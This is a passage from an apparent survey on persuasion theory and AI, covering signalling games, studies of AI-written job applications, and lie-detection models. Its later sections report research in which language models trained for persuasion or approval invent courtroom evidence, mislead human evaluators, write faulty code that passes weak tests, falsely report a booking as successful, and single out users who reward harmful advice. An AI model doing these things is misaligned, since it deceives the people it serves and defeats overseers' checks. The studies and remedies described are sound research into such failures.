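A strong letter costs the same for both kinds of student, but the professor gains more from placing a strong one. Suppose he writes strong letters for all strong students and for a share q of the typical ones. An employer who reads a strong letter then believes the student is strong with probability 1/(1 + q). If q were below 1/2, she would hire everyone with a strong letter, and he would write one for every typical student, since 6 is more than 4. If q were above 1/2, she would hire nobody, and he would stop writing strong letters. So q is 1/2, the probability is 2/3, and she is indifferent between hiring and not hiring.

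She therefore hires with some probability p after a strong letter. The professor must be indifferent between writing and not writing one for a typical student, since otherwise he would always write one or never would. So 6p = 4, and p is 2/3. His expected payoff from a typical student is then zero. His expected payoff from a strong student is 10 × 2/3 − 4 = 8/3, and half his students are strong, so his average payoff is 4/3.

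An AI assistant now reduces the effort of writing a strong letter to 1. The same condition becomes 6p = 1, so the employer acts on a strong letter only one time in six. The professor's average payoff falls to ½ × (10/6 − 1) = 1/3, even though each letter takes him a quarter of the effort it did before.

A strong letter is as informative as before. The professor still writes one for half of the typical students, and the employer's belief after reading one is still 2/3. But she has to ignore more of them, because if she acted on letters that take little effort as often as on those that take more, he would write them for everybody. This doesn't hurt her, because hiring after a strong letter gained her nothing on average anyway. Strong students lose most, since their chance of a job falls from 2/3 to 1/6.

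For any cost c up to 6, the employer heeds a strong letter with probability c/6, and the professor's payoff is c/3. When letters cost nothing, the game becomes cheap talk and she hires nobody. (At every cost there is also a babbling equilibrium, with only weak letters.)

According to Immorlica and colleagues, the professor loses out because he can't commit to not using the AI. He would do better still if, like the prosecutor, he could commit to a policy. The same letters, for every strong student and half of the typical ones, would then get every recipient a job. If each letter cost 1, this would be worth 5.75 to him instead of 1/3.

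If a letter persuades because it is hard to write, each writer gains from an easier way to write it, but writers as a group can lose. This result is more general than the exact probabilities, which shouldn't be taken as a forecast because they hold only if the employer randomises in the right proportion and knows how hard a letter is to write.

### Who gains most from the AI

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, allow the AI to improve some people's letters more than others'. In their model, the quality of a letter or pitch is

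s = a + e + G·b + ε

where a is the sender's effort, e is expertise, b is the boost that this sender gets from AI, and ε is noise. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The receiver sees only s and knows whether AI is available. She estimates the sender's expertise and pays a fixed share r of her estimate.

Effort a lowers the sender's payoff by a²/2. If the receiver raises her estimate of ability by π for each extra unit of quality, one more unit of effort gains the sender rπ, so every sender chooses a = rπ. The receiver can work out this effort and subtract it from the quality she observes. Letters in this model therefore reveal ability because experts write better ones with the same effort, whereas the professor's letters informed the employer because he chose when to make an effort.

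The receiver can subtract the average boost in the same way. If AI improved every letter by the same amount, her estimates would be as accurate as before. The harm comes from differences in the boost, which she can't see. Write σ_e², σ_b² and σ_ε² for the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and σ_eb for the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if they gain less. Her average squared error is

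σ_e² − (σ_e² + σ_eb)² / (σ_e² + σ_b² + 2σ_eb + σ_ε²)

Without AI, the terms with b in them disappear. Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the result with variances of 1 for expertise and noise and 2 for the boost. These values give the following errors, on a scale where a receiver who saw no letter at all would have an error of 1:

| How the boost varies | Covariance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
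| No AI | None | 0.50 |
| Larger for non-experts | −0.5 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated to expertise | 0 | 0.75 |
| Somewhat larger for experts | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Much larger for experts | 1 | 0.33 |

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it only adds noise. If it is larger for non-experts, it also makes their letters more like experts' letters, so the remaining differences are mostly accidental. The receiver is worse off than before even if the boost is somewhat larger for experts. She gains only when the covariance between expertise and boost exceeds 0.62, which here means a correlation of about 0.44. Above that level, the AI widens the gap between experts and others by more than it adds noise.

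In theory, a very negative covariance could also help, because non-experts' letters would be more polished than experts' and the receiver could treat polish as a bad sign. It can help this way only if the standard deviation of the boost is more than twice that of expertise, which is impossible with the variances above. Cowgill and colleagues think it unlikely in practice.

They find a large boost for experts more plausible. They illustrate this with a demonstration by the science communicator Cleo Abram, in which she and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. About 3,000 people judged the results blind. The AI improved both sets of pictures, but it helped the artist more, because the artist could write prompts about techniques and art history.

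### Pitches with and without ChatGPT

Cowgill and colleagues tested the model in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 receivers. Some senders applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail or education. Each sender had experience in one of the two fields but wrote pitches for both. They first wrote each pitch without help and could then revise it with ChatGPT. The receivers, who had experience of hiring or investing in the field, each read eight pitches. They knew which pitches came from senders with access to ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that each sender was an expert.

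ChatGPT improved the pitches slightly, from an average rating of 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and made the ratings about 9 percent less varied. Receivers estimated on average that 45 percent of the pitches came from experts, both with and without ChatGPT, so they evidently discounted the extra polish. But the researchers conclude that access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4 to 9 percent.

That range depends on how one measures error. The lower figure comes from the receivers' uncertainty, p(1 − p), where p is the probability they gave. The higher one comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives great weight to answers that were almost exactly right. The plain squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

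The receivers were also poor judges even without ChatGPT. Their squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have had by always answering "50 percent". When senders could use ChatGPT, the share of nearly correct answers fell from 22 to 19 percent, but the share of badly wrong ones also fell, from 17 to 16 percent. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ChatGPT made receivers hesitant than that it made them less accurate. Receivers also said they would pay about 2 dollars more per pitch, on top of 37 dollars, for a background check or market research.

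The results differed by country. Among senders from English-speaking countries, the estimated covariance of boost and expertise was −0.034, and the log squared error rose by 0.17. Among senders from countries such as France, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, the covariance was 0.056, and the log squared error fell by about as much. One explanation is that someone with weak English who has spent a career in education knows the field's English terms, and so can instruct ChatGPT and judge its answers better than an outsider with equally weak English.

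This supports the idea that AI can help the reader, but not all the measures do. Receivers did not become clearly more certain about these senders, whose pitches also improved less than those of senders from English-speaking countries, the opposite of what the model predicts. If the gap arose because ChatGPT was hard to use in a second language in 2023, better models may have closed it since.

### Applications on Freelancer.com

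Laboratory experiments can't show how a whole market adapts, but two studies use data from a real online market, Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers send a bid and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored each proposal on nine criteria to measure how well it fitted the job. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. These counted double, but they counted as zero if the worker had copied almost the whole text from another of his proposals. The other four covered general qualities such as correct English and relevant experience.

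Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better on this scale improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering his bid by about 26 dollars, when bids ranged from 30 to 250 dollars. Employers valued tailoring to the job, but showed no clear willingness to pay for the general qualities, which a worker could perfect once and reuse in every application.

Employers paid attention to the text of applications even though workers spent only about a minute and a half on an average one. Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes and has little information besides the bids. The same worker wrote a better-tailored proposal when he spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job once hired.

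Galdin and Silbert then looked at applications from late March 2024 onwards, over a year after the release of ChatGPT. Among the applications that employers seem to have considered, an improvement of one standard deviation was worth this much as a reduction in the bid:

| Feature of the application | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Better reputation on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |

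The first row understates the decline because proposals' scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation now covered more points. The value of one point on the 18-point scale fell from about $9.20 to $3.30. Proposals also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write.

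Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that tool on 19 April 2023. Workers on the more expensive membership plans could generate a tailored letter with one click, and employers couldn't see who had done so. The data cover 5.8 million bids over eight months. The study measures tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shares with the job post.

Using the tool increased tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access increased tailoring most for workers who had previously written generic letters, so their letters became more like everyone else's. Access may also have raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5 percent, but robustness checks did not support this estimate.

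After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link with job offers disappeared. Tailoring counted for 70 percent less than before in AI-written letters and 36 percent less in letters written without the tool, though some of the latter may have come from ChatGPT or another outside program. Employers who had hired before the launch discounted tailoring by about half, and those who hadn't by a little over a quarter.

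These last results come from comparing the whole market before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the tool may not be the only cause. But the discount appeared within the first month and lasted, and Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline using a different way of scoring letters.

Both studies fit the negative covariance in Cowgill and colleagues' model better than the positive one. Cowgill and colleagues' encouraging result for foreign senders doesn't seem to carry over to the market Galdin and Silbert studied, even though about half of the workers in their pre-ChatGPT sample lived in India or Pakistan, which Cowgill and colleagues don't class as English-speaking. The comparison is loose, because Cui and colleagues sorted workers by how they used to write, not by how well they did the job.

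### Cover letters for four Dutch employers

Freelance jobs are small, and workers have public ratings. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied graduates looking for a first full-time job, whose letters are longer and matter more. In 2024, they gave 137 students at the universities of Tilburg and Utrecht an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. About half could use the free version of ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the chosen firm graded each application without knowing about the experiment.

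ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, an increase that is only weakly significant with so few students. As on Freelancer.com, the weakest letters improved most. Spelling and grammar errors fell by more than a third, but the words got longer and the text became harder to read. The recruiters were no more inclined to invite the students to an interview.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues explain this by which parts of the letter improved. The gains were clear in the introduction and the closing, while recruiters who decided on interviews cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. In nearly three quarters of the recorded conversations, students had asked ChatGPT for help with the content of the motivation section. The explanation is plausible, because ChatGPT can only invent a reason for wanting the job if the student doesn't supply one. But the estimated improvement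 was 0.15 standard deviations in the motivation section and 0.25 in the introduction, and the sample is too small to show reliably that the two differ.

In a second experiment, 401 people who work in recruitment each graded five letters from a pool of 12 of the students' letters. One group knew nothing about ChatGPT's role. A second knew that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters but not which ones, and a third knew which ones. The second group also guessed which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance.

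The third group rated good unaided letters higher than the second group did, but only slightly higher than the group that had heard nothing about ChatGPT, and that slight difference could be chance. The researchers conclude that recruiters reward good letters when they know that a person wrote them unaided. Another reading is that suspicion hurt these letters and certainty removed the harm, since the second group was less inclined than the uninformed group to interview their writers. This would match the discount on unassisted letters that Cui and colleagues found. The evidence is thin, however, because only two of the 12 letters were both unaided and in the top third.

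### A simulated market without letters

None of these field studies measured ability directly, so they could not observe whether employers now hire less able people. Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect with a model of the market. They assumed that abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and that each worker chose his effort and bid to suit his chances of being hired. This let them infer each worker's ability and his cost of doing the job from the bids and the time spent. They used only data from before ChatGPT, when the letters still worked as signals.

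According to these estimates, employers would pay about 52 dollars more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher, and the correlation between ability and the quality of a proposal was 0.55. The researchers then removed the proposals from the model and let workers compete only on their bids and visible records. In this simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

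Employers lose the information in the proposals, and more able workers can't easily win by underbidding because their costs tend to be higher. Average wages fall by 5 percent and the number of hires by 1.5 percent. Workers as a group lose 4 percent of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers gain very slightly, because the lower wages more than offset the lower ability of the workers they hire.

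The simulation describes an extreme case, in which proposals contain no information about ability. In the real market of 2024, employers still valued a better proposal at about 15 dollars. The results also depend on the assumption that effort is a sign of ability. If some workers took longer because they read slowly or had fewer other jobs to apply for, the model would overestimate their ability.

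The actual effect on wages and hiring is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid fell from 113 dollars before ChatGPT to 108 dollars afterwards, close to the simulated drop. But applications per job more than doubled in the same period, which alone could have pushed wages down. Cui and colleagues followed the market for about five months after the AI tool launched and found no visible change in bids, wages, hiring or completed jobs. The mix of people hired could still have changed without affecting these totals.

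Abbas Nejad and colleagues also simulated a market in which the best firms try to hire the best graduates and AI improves weak applicants' letters most. Matching becomes up to 0.8 percent less efficient than in a market without AI. The change in who gets hired on the simulated Freelancer.com might suggest a larger loss, but the two figures measure different things. Galdin and Silbert also estimate a small combined loss to workers and employers, of about 1 percent. In both simulations, the loss falls mainly on able people whom employers can no longer recognise.

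### What employers use instead

On Freelancer.com, employers relied more on reputation after the launch of the AI tool. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 percent stronger, and the dollar values from Galdin and Silbert are consistent with this shift. A record of completed jobs is hard to fake by writing a better proposal. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal.

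Reputation also doesn't help people who don't have one yet. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, workers who had never been hired on the platform sent 13 percent of the applications before ChatGPT and 21 percent afterwards. The letter was their main way to stand out. First-time job seekers and university applicants are in a similar position, and Cui and colleagues expect the loss of information to do more harm in those settings.

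In a survey by Cowgill and colleagues, recruiters most often named interviews as the signal they would prefer over written text, and investors named market research. Both take the receiver's time or money, whereas letters written before language models mostly took the sender's. The researchers also raise the possibility that employers will rely instead on group characteristics such as race. Earlier studies found that employers did this after American "ban the box" laws stopped them from asking applicants about criminal records.

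Applicants may still be able to show effort by improving the AI's draft. On Freelancer.com, workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer on a letter, their chance of an offer was higher by two thirds of the average offer rate. Cui and colleagues warn that the extra time may not have caused the increase, since people probably spend more time on jobs that suit them.

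A market could also replace the lost cost of writing with another cost, such as a fee. If the professor with the AI assistant had to pay 5 for each strong letter, the total cost would be 6, just enough to make strong letters for typical students not worth writing. The employer could then trust every strong letter. Even after the fee, the professor's average payoff would rise from 1/3 to 2.

Limits on the number of applications could do something similar without charging anyone. Freelancer.com allows six bids a month on its free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool. A worker with six bids has much more reason than one with 100 to save them for jobs he could do well, even if AI writes his letters. An employer who knew how many bids an applicant had left could treat his bid as some evidence that he thought he could do the job well, but Freelancer.com doesn't show employers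 which plan a worker is on.

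## Verifiability: evidence that can be fabricated

A freelancer's record of completed jobs is hard to fake. Disclosure games go further and assume that nobody can fake evidence. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) formalizes this by listing the messages the sender may use in each state. Proof of guilt is on the list for guilty defendants but not for innocent ones. If the prosecutor can forge proof, it is on both lists, and the judge learns no more from it than from cheap talk, unless forging takes money or effort or someone might expose it. Many real cases lie in between. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) models them as "Weakly Verified Disclosure", in which the sender risks little by fabricating evidence because checks rarely catch lies.

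### When forging pays

Suppose the prosecutor has real proof against every guilty defendant and can forge it against innocent ones. The judge checks each piece of proof with probability q, and a check always exposes a forgery. A conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, and an exposed forgery costs him F. When the judge sees proof and finds nothing wrong with it, she convicts with probability r. Forging proof against an innocent defendant then gains him, on average,

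(1 − q)r − qF

If the judge always convicts on such proof, forging is worthwhile unless F is at least (1 − q)/q. The penalty must therefore be at least the value of a conviction when she checks half of all proof, and at least nine times that value when she checks a tenth.

Without any penalty, forging pays whenever proof has a chance of working, so the prosecutor forges it against all 70 innocent defendants in 100. The judge exposes 70q of these forgeries. After proof that she hasn't exposed, her posterior is

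0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7(1 − q))

If q is below 4/7, this is less than 0.5, so she ignores proof and acquits everyone, including the 30 defendants against whom the proof is real. If q is above 4/7, she convicts whenever the proof survives, which gives 30 + 70(1 − q) convictions. At 4/7 that makes 60, twice as many as the prosecutor gets when he can't forge and as many as he gets with commitment. He can't promise to forge only some of the time, but the checks remove just enough forgeries to have the same effect. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) similarly finds, in a model where the sender also chooses what to find out, that making the sender's claims more verifiable benefits the sender much as more commitment power would.

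A penalty that is too small to stop forging can still reduce it. Suppose the penalty F is 1 and the judge checks a quarter of the proof. The prosecutor forges proof against 40 innocent defendants. The judge exposes ten of the forgeries, so half of the remaining proof is real. She convicts on it one time in three, which leaves the prosecutor indifferent between forging and not forging. Two thirds of the guilty defendants go free because she can't tell the real proof from the forgeries she missed. With a penalty slightly above 3, the prosecutor would stop forging and the judge could convict all 30 guilty defendants.

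### A prosecutor who plans for the checks

A prosecutor with commitment can adjust his lies to the checks in advance. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a sender who claims that the state is good or bad, while a detector flags each false claim with probability q. There is no penalty. In the courtroom, the prosecutor calls every guilty defendant guilty, and does the same to a share y of the innocent ones. The judge convicts on unflagged claims as long as

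0.3 ≥ 0.7y(1 − q)

so his best y is 3/(7(1 − q)). Per 100 cases, this gives:

| Chance that the detector flags a lie | Lies | Lies flagged | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 1/4 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 1/2 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 70 | 40 | 60 |

Until q reaches 4/7, better detection makes the prosecutor lie more often, and the judge is still right only 70 times in 100. Above 4/7, her verdicts improve because he is already lying about every innocent defendant and can't lie more often to compensate.

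Above that point, his best plan is one that a real prosecutor would probably not try. At q = 0.8, he calls more than half of the guilty defendants innocent. If the detector flags the claim, the judge knows that the defendant is guilty. If it doesn't, she still puts the probability of guilt at 0.5, because the prosecutor hardly ever calls an innocent defendant innocent. This plan gets him about 47 convictions, compared with 44 if he called everyone guilty.

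Better detection can even harm the judge if the prosecutor's commitment binds only some of the time. Suppose it binds in a third of cases. If q is below about 0.36, the judge never believes a claim of guilt, so the prosecutor calls everyone innocent and lets the detector expose some of the guilty. All the resulting convictions are correct. Once q passes that level, the judge believes the prosecutor's claims of guilt, and he again gets 60 convictions, half of them wrong. The judge's accuracy falls from about 81 to 70 correct verdicts in 100.

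Min and Ederer also show that detection makes no difference, however good it is, when there are more than two states or messages. With free text, the prosecutor could use "the burglar was nine feet tall" as his recommendation to convict. The sentence is false whether or not the defendant is guilty, so the judge learns nothing about guilt when it is flagged as a lie. This works only if the judge knows that the sentence means "convict", and an ordinary reader would stop trusting a prosecutor who made such claims.

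People don't seem to respond to checking as the theory predicts. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler had 240 students play a game about the colour of a ball, in which the computer flagged false messages with a probability of 0, 25, 50 or 75 percent. Senders did not lie more when flags were more likely, so fact-checking helped receivers. The theory also predicts that checking helps in this game once the probability exceeds one half. The researchers think senders may have avoided lying more because they dislike lying, are less sophisticated than the theory assumes, or don't expect receivers to update correctly. A language model trained to persuade might behave more as the theory predicts, because training rewards whatever persuades.

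If checking costs money, the receiver also has to decide what to check. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver in *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), senders with very good news make precise, true claims. Senders with very bad news imitate them, so the receiver inspects some of the precise claims at random. Senders whose news is in between make a vague claim, which the receiver never inspects. Some senders must still lie, because the receiver wouldn't pay for inspections if every claim were true.

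### Training a prosecutor to win

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests what a language model learns when it is trained only to persuade. It uses 1,221 Old Bailey trials that Cheng and colleagues had turned into persuasion games, with 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, so a claim that matches nothing on the list is a fabrication.

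The prosecutors were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which read three rounds of argument and gave a probability of guilt after each. A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and was told to demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". The prosecutor trained for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Its reward was the rise in the juror's probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

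Against the stubborn juror, the average rise in belief went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The maximum possible rise was 0.9, so the trained prosecutors left the juror with almost no doubt. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73 percent when the 4B model had trained against a neutral juror.

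In a trial for stealing a sailor's clothes, the trained 4B model began with real items from the file and got the juror to 0.45. It then invented a note in the defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes", and surveillance video from a public house, which no court sitting before 1914 could have had. Neither item was in the file. Nobody had told the model to invent evidence, and its prompt included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

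Unlike the forger in the earlier example, however, the prosecutor in this courtroom faced no penalty and no checks, and the juror was told that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". The juror was playing a disclosure game while the prosecutor was free to forge. A stubborn juror also asks for decisive proof, which many of the files don't contain. Under these rules the prosecutor gains by forging, and it learned to do so within 100 steps of ordinary training.

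### Which strategies the training favoured

To track other changes, Wei and colleagues extended an existing list of persuasion strategies to 42. They class 31 as aligned, or acceptable, and 11 as misaligned. Of the misaligned ones, four distort the facts and seven put pressure on the receiver. These five matter most in the trials:

| Strategy | Kind | What the prosecutor does |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Distortive | Cites evidence that isn't in the file |
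| Misrepresentation | Distortive | Distorts an item that is in the file |
| Belief coercion | Coercive | Tells the juror what probability or verdict to reach |
| Procedural manipulation | Coercive | Misstates the burden or standard of proof |
| Authority impersonation | Coercive | Gives orders in the voice of the court or another authority |

The others are false promises, rumours, threats, social punishment, creating dependency and discouragement. The line between the two groups is debatable. Time pressure, appeals to fear and playing on a person's existing beliefs count as acceptable, while telling a juror that the evidence puts guilt above 90 percent counts as coercion. The count of fabricated claims depends much less on how tactics are classified.

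Training increased the use of false information, misrepresentation and belief coercion the most. In 8,800 conversations from the two models, these strategies were also among those most strongly associated with a high final belief, after adjusting for differences between trials, models and prompts. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, were associated with high final beliefs too. The reward doesn't distinguish acceptable strategies from unacceptable ones, so training can favour whichever are easiest for the model to discover.

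After training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two games they had not trained on, and the 8B model's count of fabrications more than doubled. In one game, from earlier work by Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house that may have up to five features, such as a garage or a garden. In the other, a nutritionist advises a tired patient using five statements about food and exercise, three of which are true.

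### Lying or failing to notice

A model may invent a video knowing that the file doesn't contain it, or because it has lost track of what the file contains. Only the first is a lie by Sobel's definition, but both mislead the juror equally.

Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, the model returned to the trial just before the claim had appeared, and the judge interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully.

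Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but given the same claims, models from later in training accepted more of them as true. The models also made more mistakes in the courtroom version. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes partly from deception and partly from a failure to recognise false claims. However, all the claims in the test were false, so a model that had merely become more likely to answer "true" would have produced the same pattern. Including real evidence would have distinguished this tendency from a failure to recognise false claims.

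### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies, all on trials with the stubborn juror. The simplest was to list all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbid the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2 percent for the 4B model and 13.8 percent for the 8B model.

They then also trained the models to imitate 614 clean conversations, which contained no misaligned strategy. The reductions were 19.2 and 27.2 percent when the clean conversations were a model's own, and 45.1 and 16.4 percent when they came from the stronger model GPT-5.4-mini.

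These gains faded once the models were trained for belief alone, although the ones that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better. In one trial, the 4B model wrote in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented a letter that didn't exist. Knowing the rules evidently didn't prevent violations when breaking them brought a higher reward.

The next remedy changed the reward. An auditor, the same model as the juror, read each conversation and subtracted 0.3 for every misaligned strategy it found. The table shows the results after 200 steps, with the guidance in the prompt throughout:

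| Model and starting point | Reduction in misaligned strategies | Increase in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no demonstrations | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8B, no demonstrations | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Combining guidance, penalties and demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best trade-off between honesty and persuasion, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Demonstrations that the models made themselves added little once there were penalties. The combination still shifted beliefs less than training for belief alone, which had increased the belief shift by 76 percent for the 4B model and 132 percent for the 8B model.

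The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because of how they were designed. If the auditor notices a fabrication with probability q, inventing evidence is still worthwhile whenever it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3q. The auditor also penalises each kind of strategy only once, so six fabricated claims bring no larger penalty than one. An obvious next step would be to penalise each fabricated claim separately.

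Finally, the researchers trained the models to recognise fabrications while they were learning to persuade. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrases of it, and copies with one detail changed, so that the models couldn't rely on length or style. The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabricated claims but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The models trained with penalties behaved better, but didn't get significantly better at recognising fabrications.

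### A model as juror and auditor

The same model was the juror, the auditor during training and the auditor that measured the results. Penalties may therefore have taught the prosecutors partly to avoid what this auditor detects. Doctoral students in natural language processing reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts, but they saw the auditor's answers first. The conversations also came only from untrained models and models trained with penalties, so the check left out the models that fabricated most. The large rise in fabrication is still unlikely to be an artefact, because those models' fabrications were probably easier to spot and the auditor was told not to count doubtful claims.

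How a juror reacts to forged evidence is less certain. The remedies ranked similarly when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, but no experiment used a juror who knew the evidence might be false. Such a juror might discount a sudden confession or ask for the item's number in the file.

People with the means to check can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had a long passage in front of them and three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about it was right. In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41 percent of wrong answers before the training and 65 percent after it, while the model's accuracy barely improved. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or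 invented evidence.

In a second task, evaluators judged computer programs, usually by running a few simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests, and the share of faulty programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points. In the forging example, this means that the chance of exposure depends on both the number of checks and what the sender has learned about them.

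### Larger models and other kinds of feedback

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in a 14B model, the largest they trained. Rewarding belief alone increased misaligned strategies, and demonstrations with penalties gave a better trade-off. They also cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which the much more capable Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. A capable model can therefore behave this way without special training in persuasion, but the test doesn't show how much such training would change its behaviour.

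Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded models of up to 27 billion parameters for approval from simulated users, and saw harmful behaviour increase. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, got an error message that the user couldn't see, and learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling instead. A filter that catches false statements can thus push a model towards persuasion that doesn't use them. In this task, letting the user see the error message would have removed the opportunity to lie.

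In another task, the model gave therapy-like advice, and only 2 percent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Adding safety examples did little to stop this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but the model then did better on standard safety tests.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalised models for their effect on the listener rather than for their strategy. Their measure compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after the conversation, so it also counts true statements that mislead. Of the five measures they tested, it agreed best with people's ratings of deception. It requires a known truth, such as whether a house has a garage,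 and a model to estimate what the listener believes.

In the house-selling game, an ordinary instruction-tuned model (Llama 3 8B) had a deception score of 0.49, and training against this measure reduced it to 0.11. The seller's success score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, but a company selling houses might. Training the model only to imitate a filtered set of conversations reduced the deception score to 0.25 and left success almost unchanged at 0.52. The scores varied widely between conversations, but in this game a seller could apparently become considerably more honest without losing buyers.

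## Manipulation: influence that leaves the receiver worse off

The deception score in the house-selling game measures how far a conversation moved a buyer's beliefs from the truth, but not whether the buyer ended up with the wrong house. For example, a buyer without a car loses little by falsely believing that a house has a garage. Persuasion theory suggests measuring harm more directly, by comparing what the receiver gets on average with what she would get if she ignored the sender.

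### Why a fully informed judge can't lose

Suppose the judge would take action a₀ if she ignored the prosecutor. After each message m, she takes her best action a(m), so, as in the obedience constraints, switching back to a₀ would gain her nothing. Adding up these conditions over all messages gives

Σ_ω μ(ω) Σ_m π(m|ω) u_R(a(m), ω) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω) u_R(a₀, ω).

The left and right sides are her expected payoffs with and without the prosecutor. In the original courtroom, both are 0.7, because the 30 correct convictions and the 30 wrong ones cancel out.

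By this test, a message is manipulative if it leaves the receiver with a lower expected payoff, under the true probabilities, than she would get by ignoring it. A sender can manipulate a receiver only if she has the wrong prior, does not know the scheme or updates incorrectly.

A frame such as the speech about rising crime gives the judge a wrong prior. Suppose 33 in 100 defendants are guilty, but the speech makes her believe that 50 are. She then sees convicting everyone as no worse than acquitting everyone, so the prosecutor can recommend conviction in every case. She follows his advice and is right 33 times in 100. If she had ignored both the speech and the recommendations, she would have acquitted everyone and been right 67 times.

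Weaker speeches do less damage. If the prosecutor always uses the best scheme for the belief he has created, the results per 100 cases are:

| Judge's starting belief in guilt | Innocent defendants convicted | Correct verdicts she expects | Correct verdicts she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (the truth) | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.40 | 45 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.45 | 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 67 | 50 | 33 |

In every row, she expects the same number from listening as from acquitting everyone, so she sees no reason to stop listening. She learns of her loss only if someone later tells her who was guilty.

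Framing doesn't always harm the receiver. If newspaper stories had already convinced the judge that half of all defendants were guilty, a calming speech that brought her estimate back to 0.33 would double her correct verdicts.

### Lies, hidden aims and bypassed reasoning

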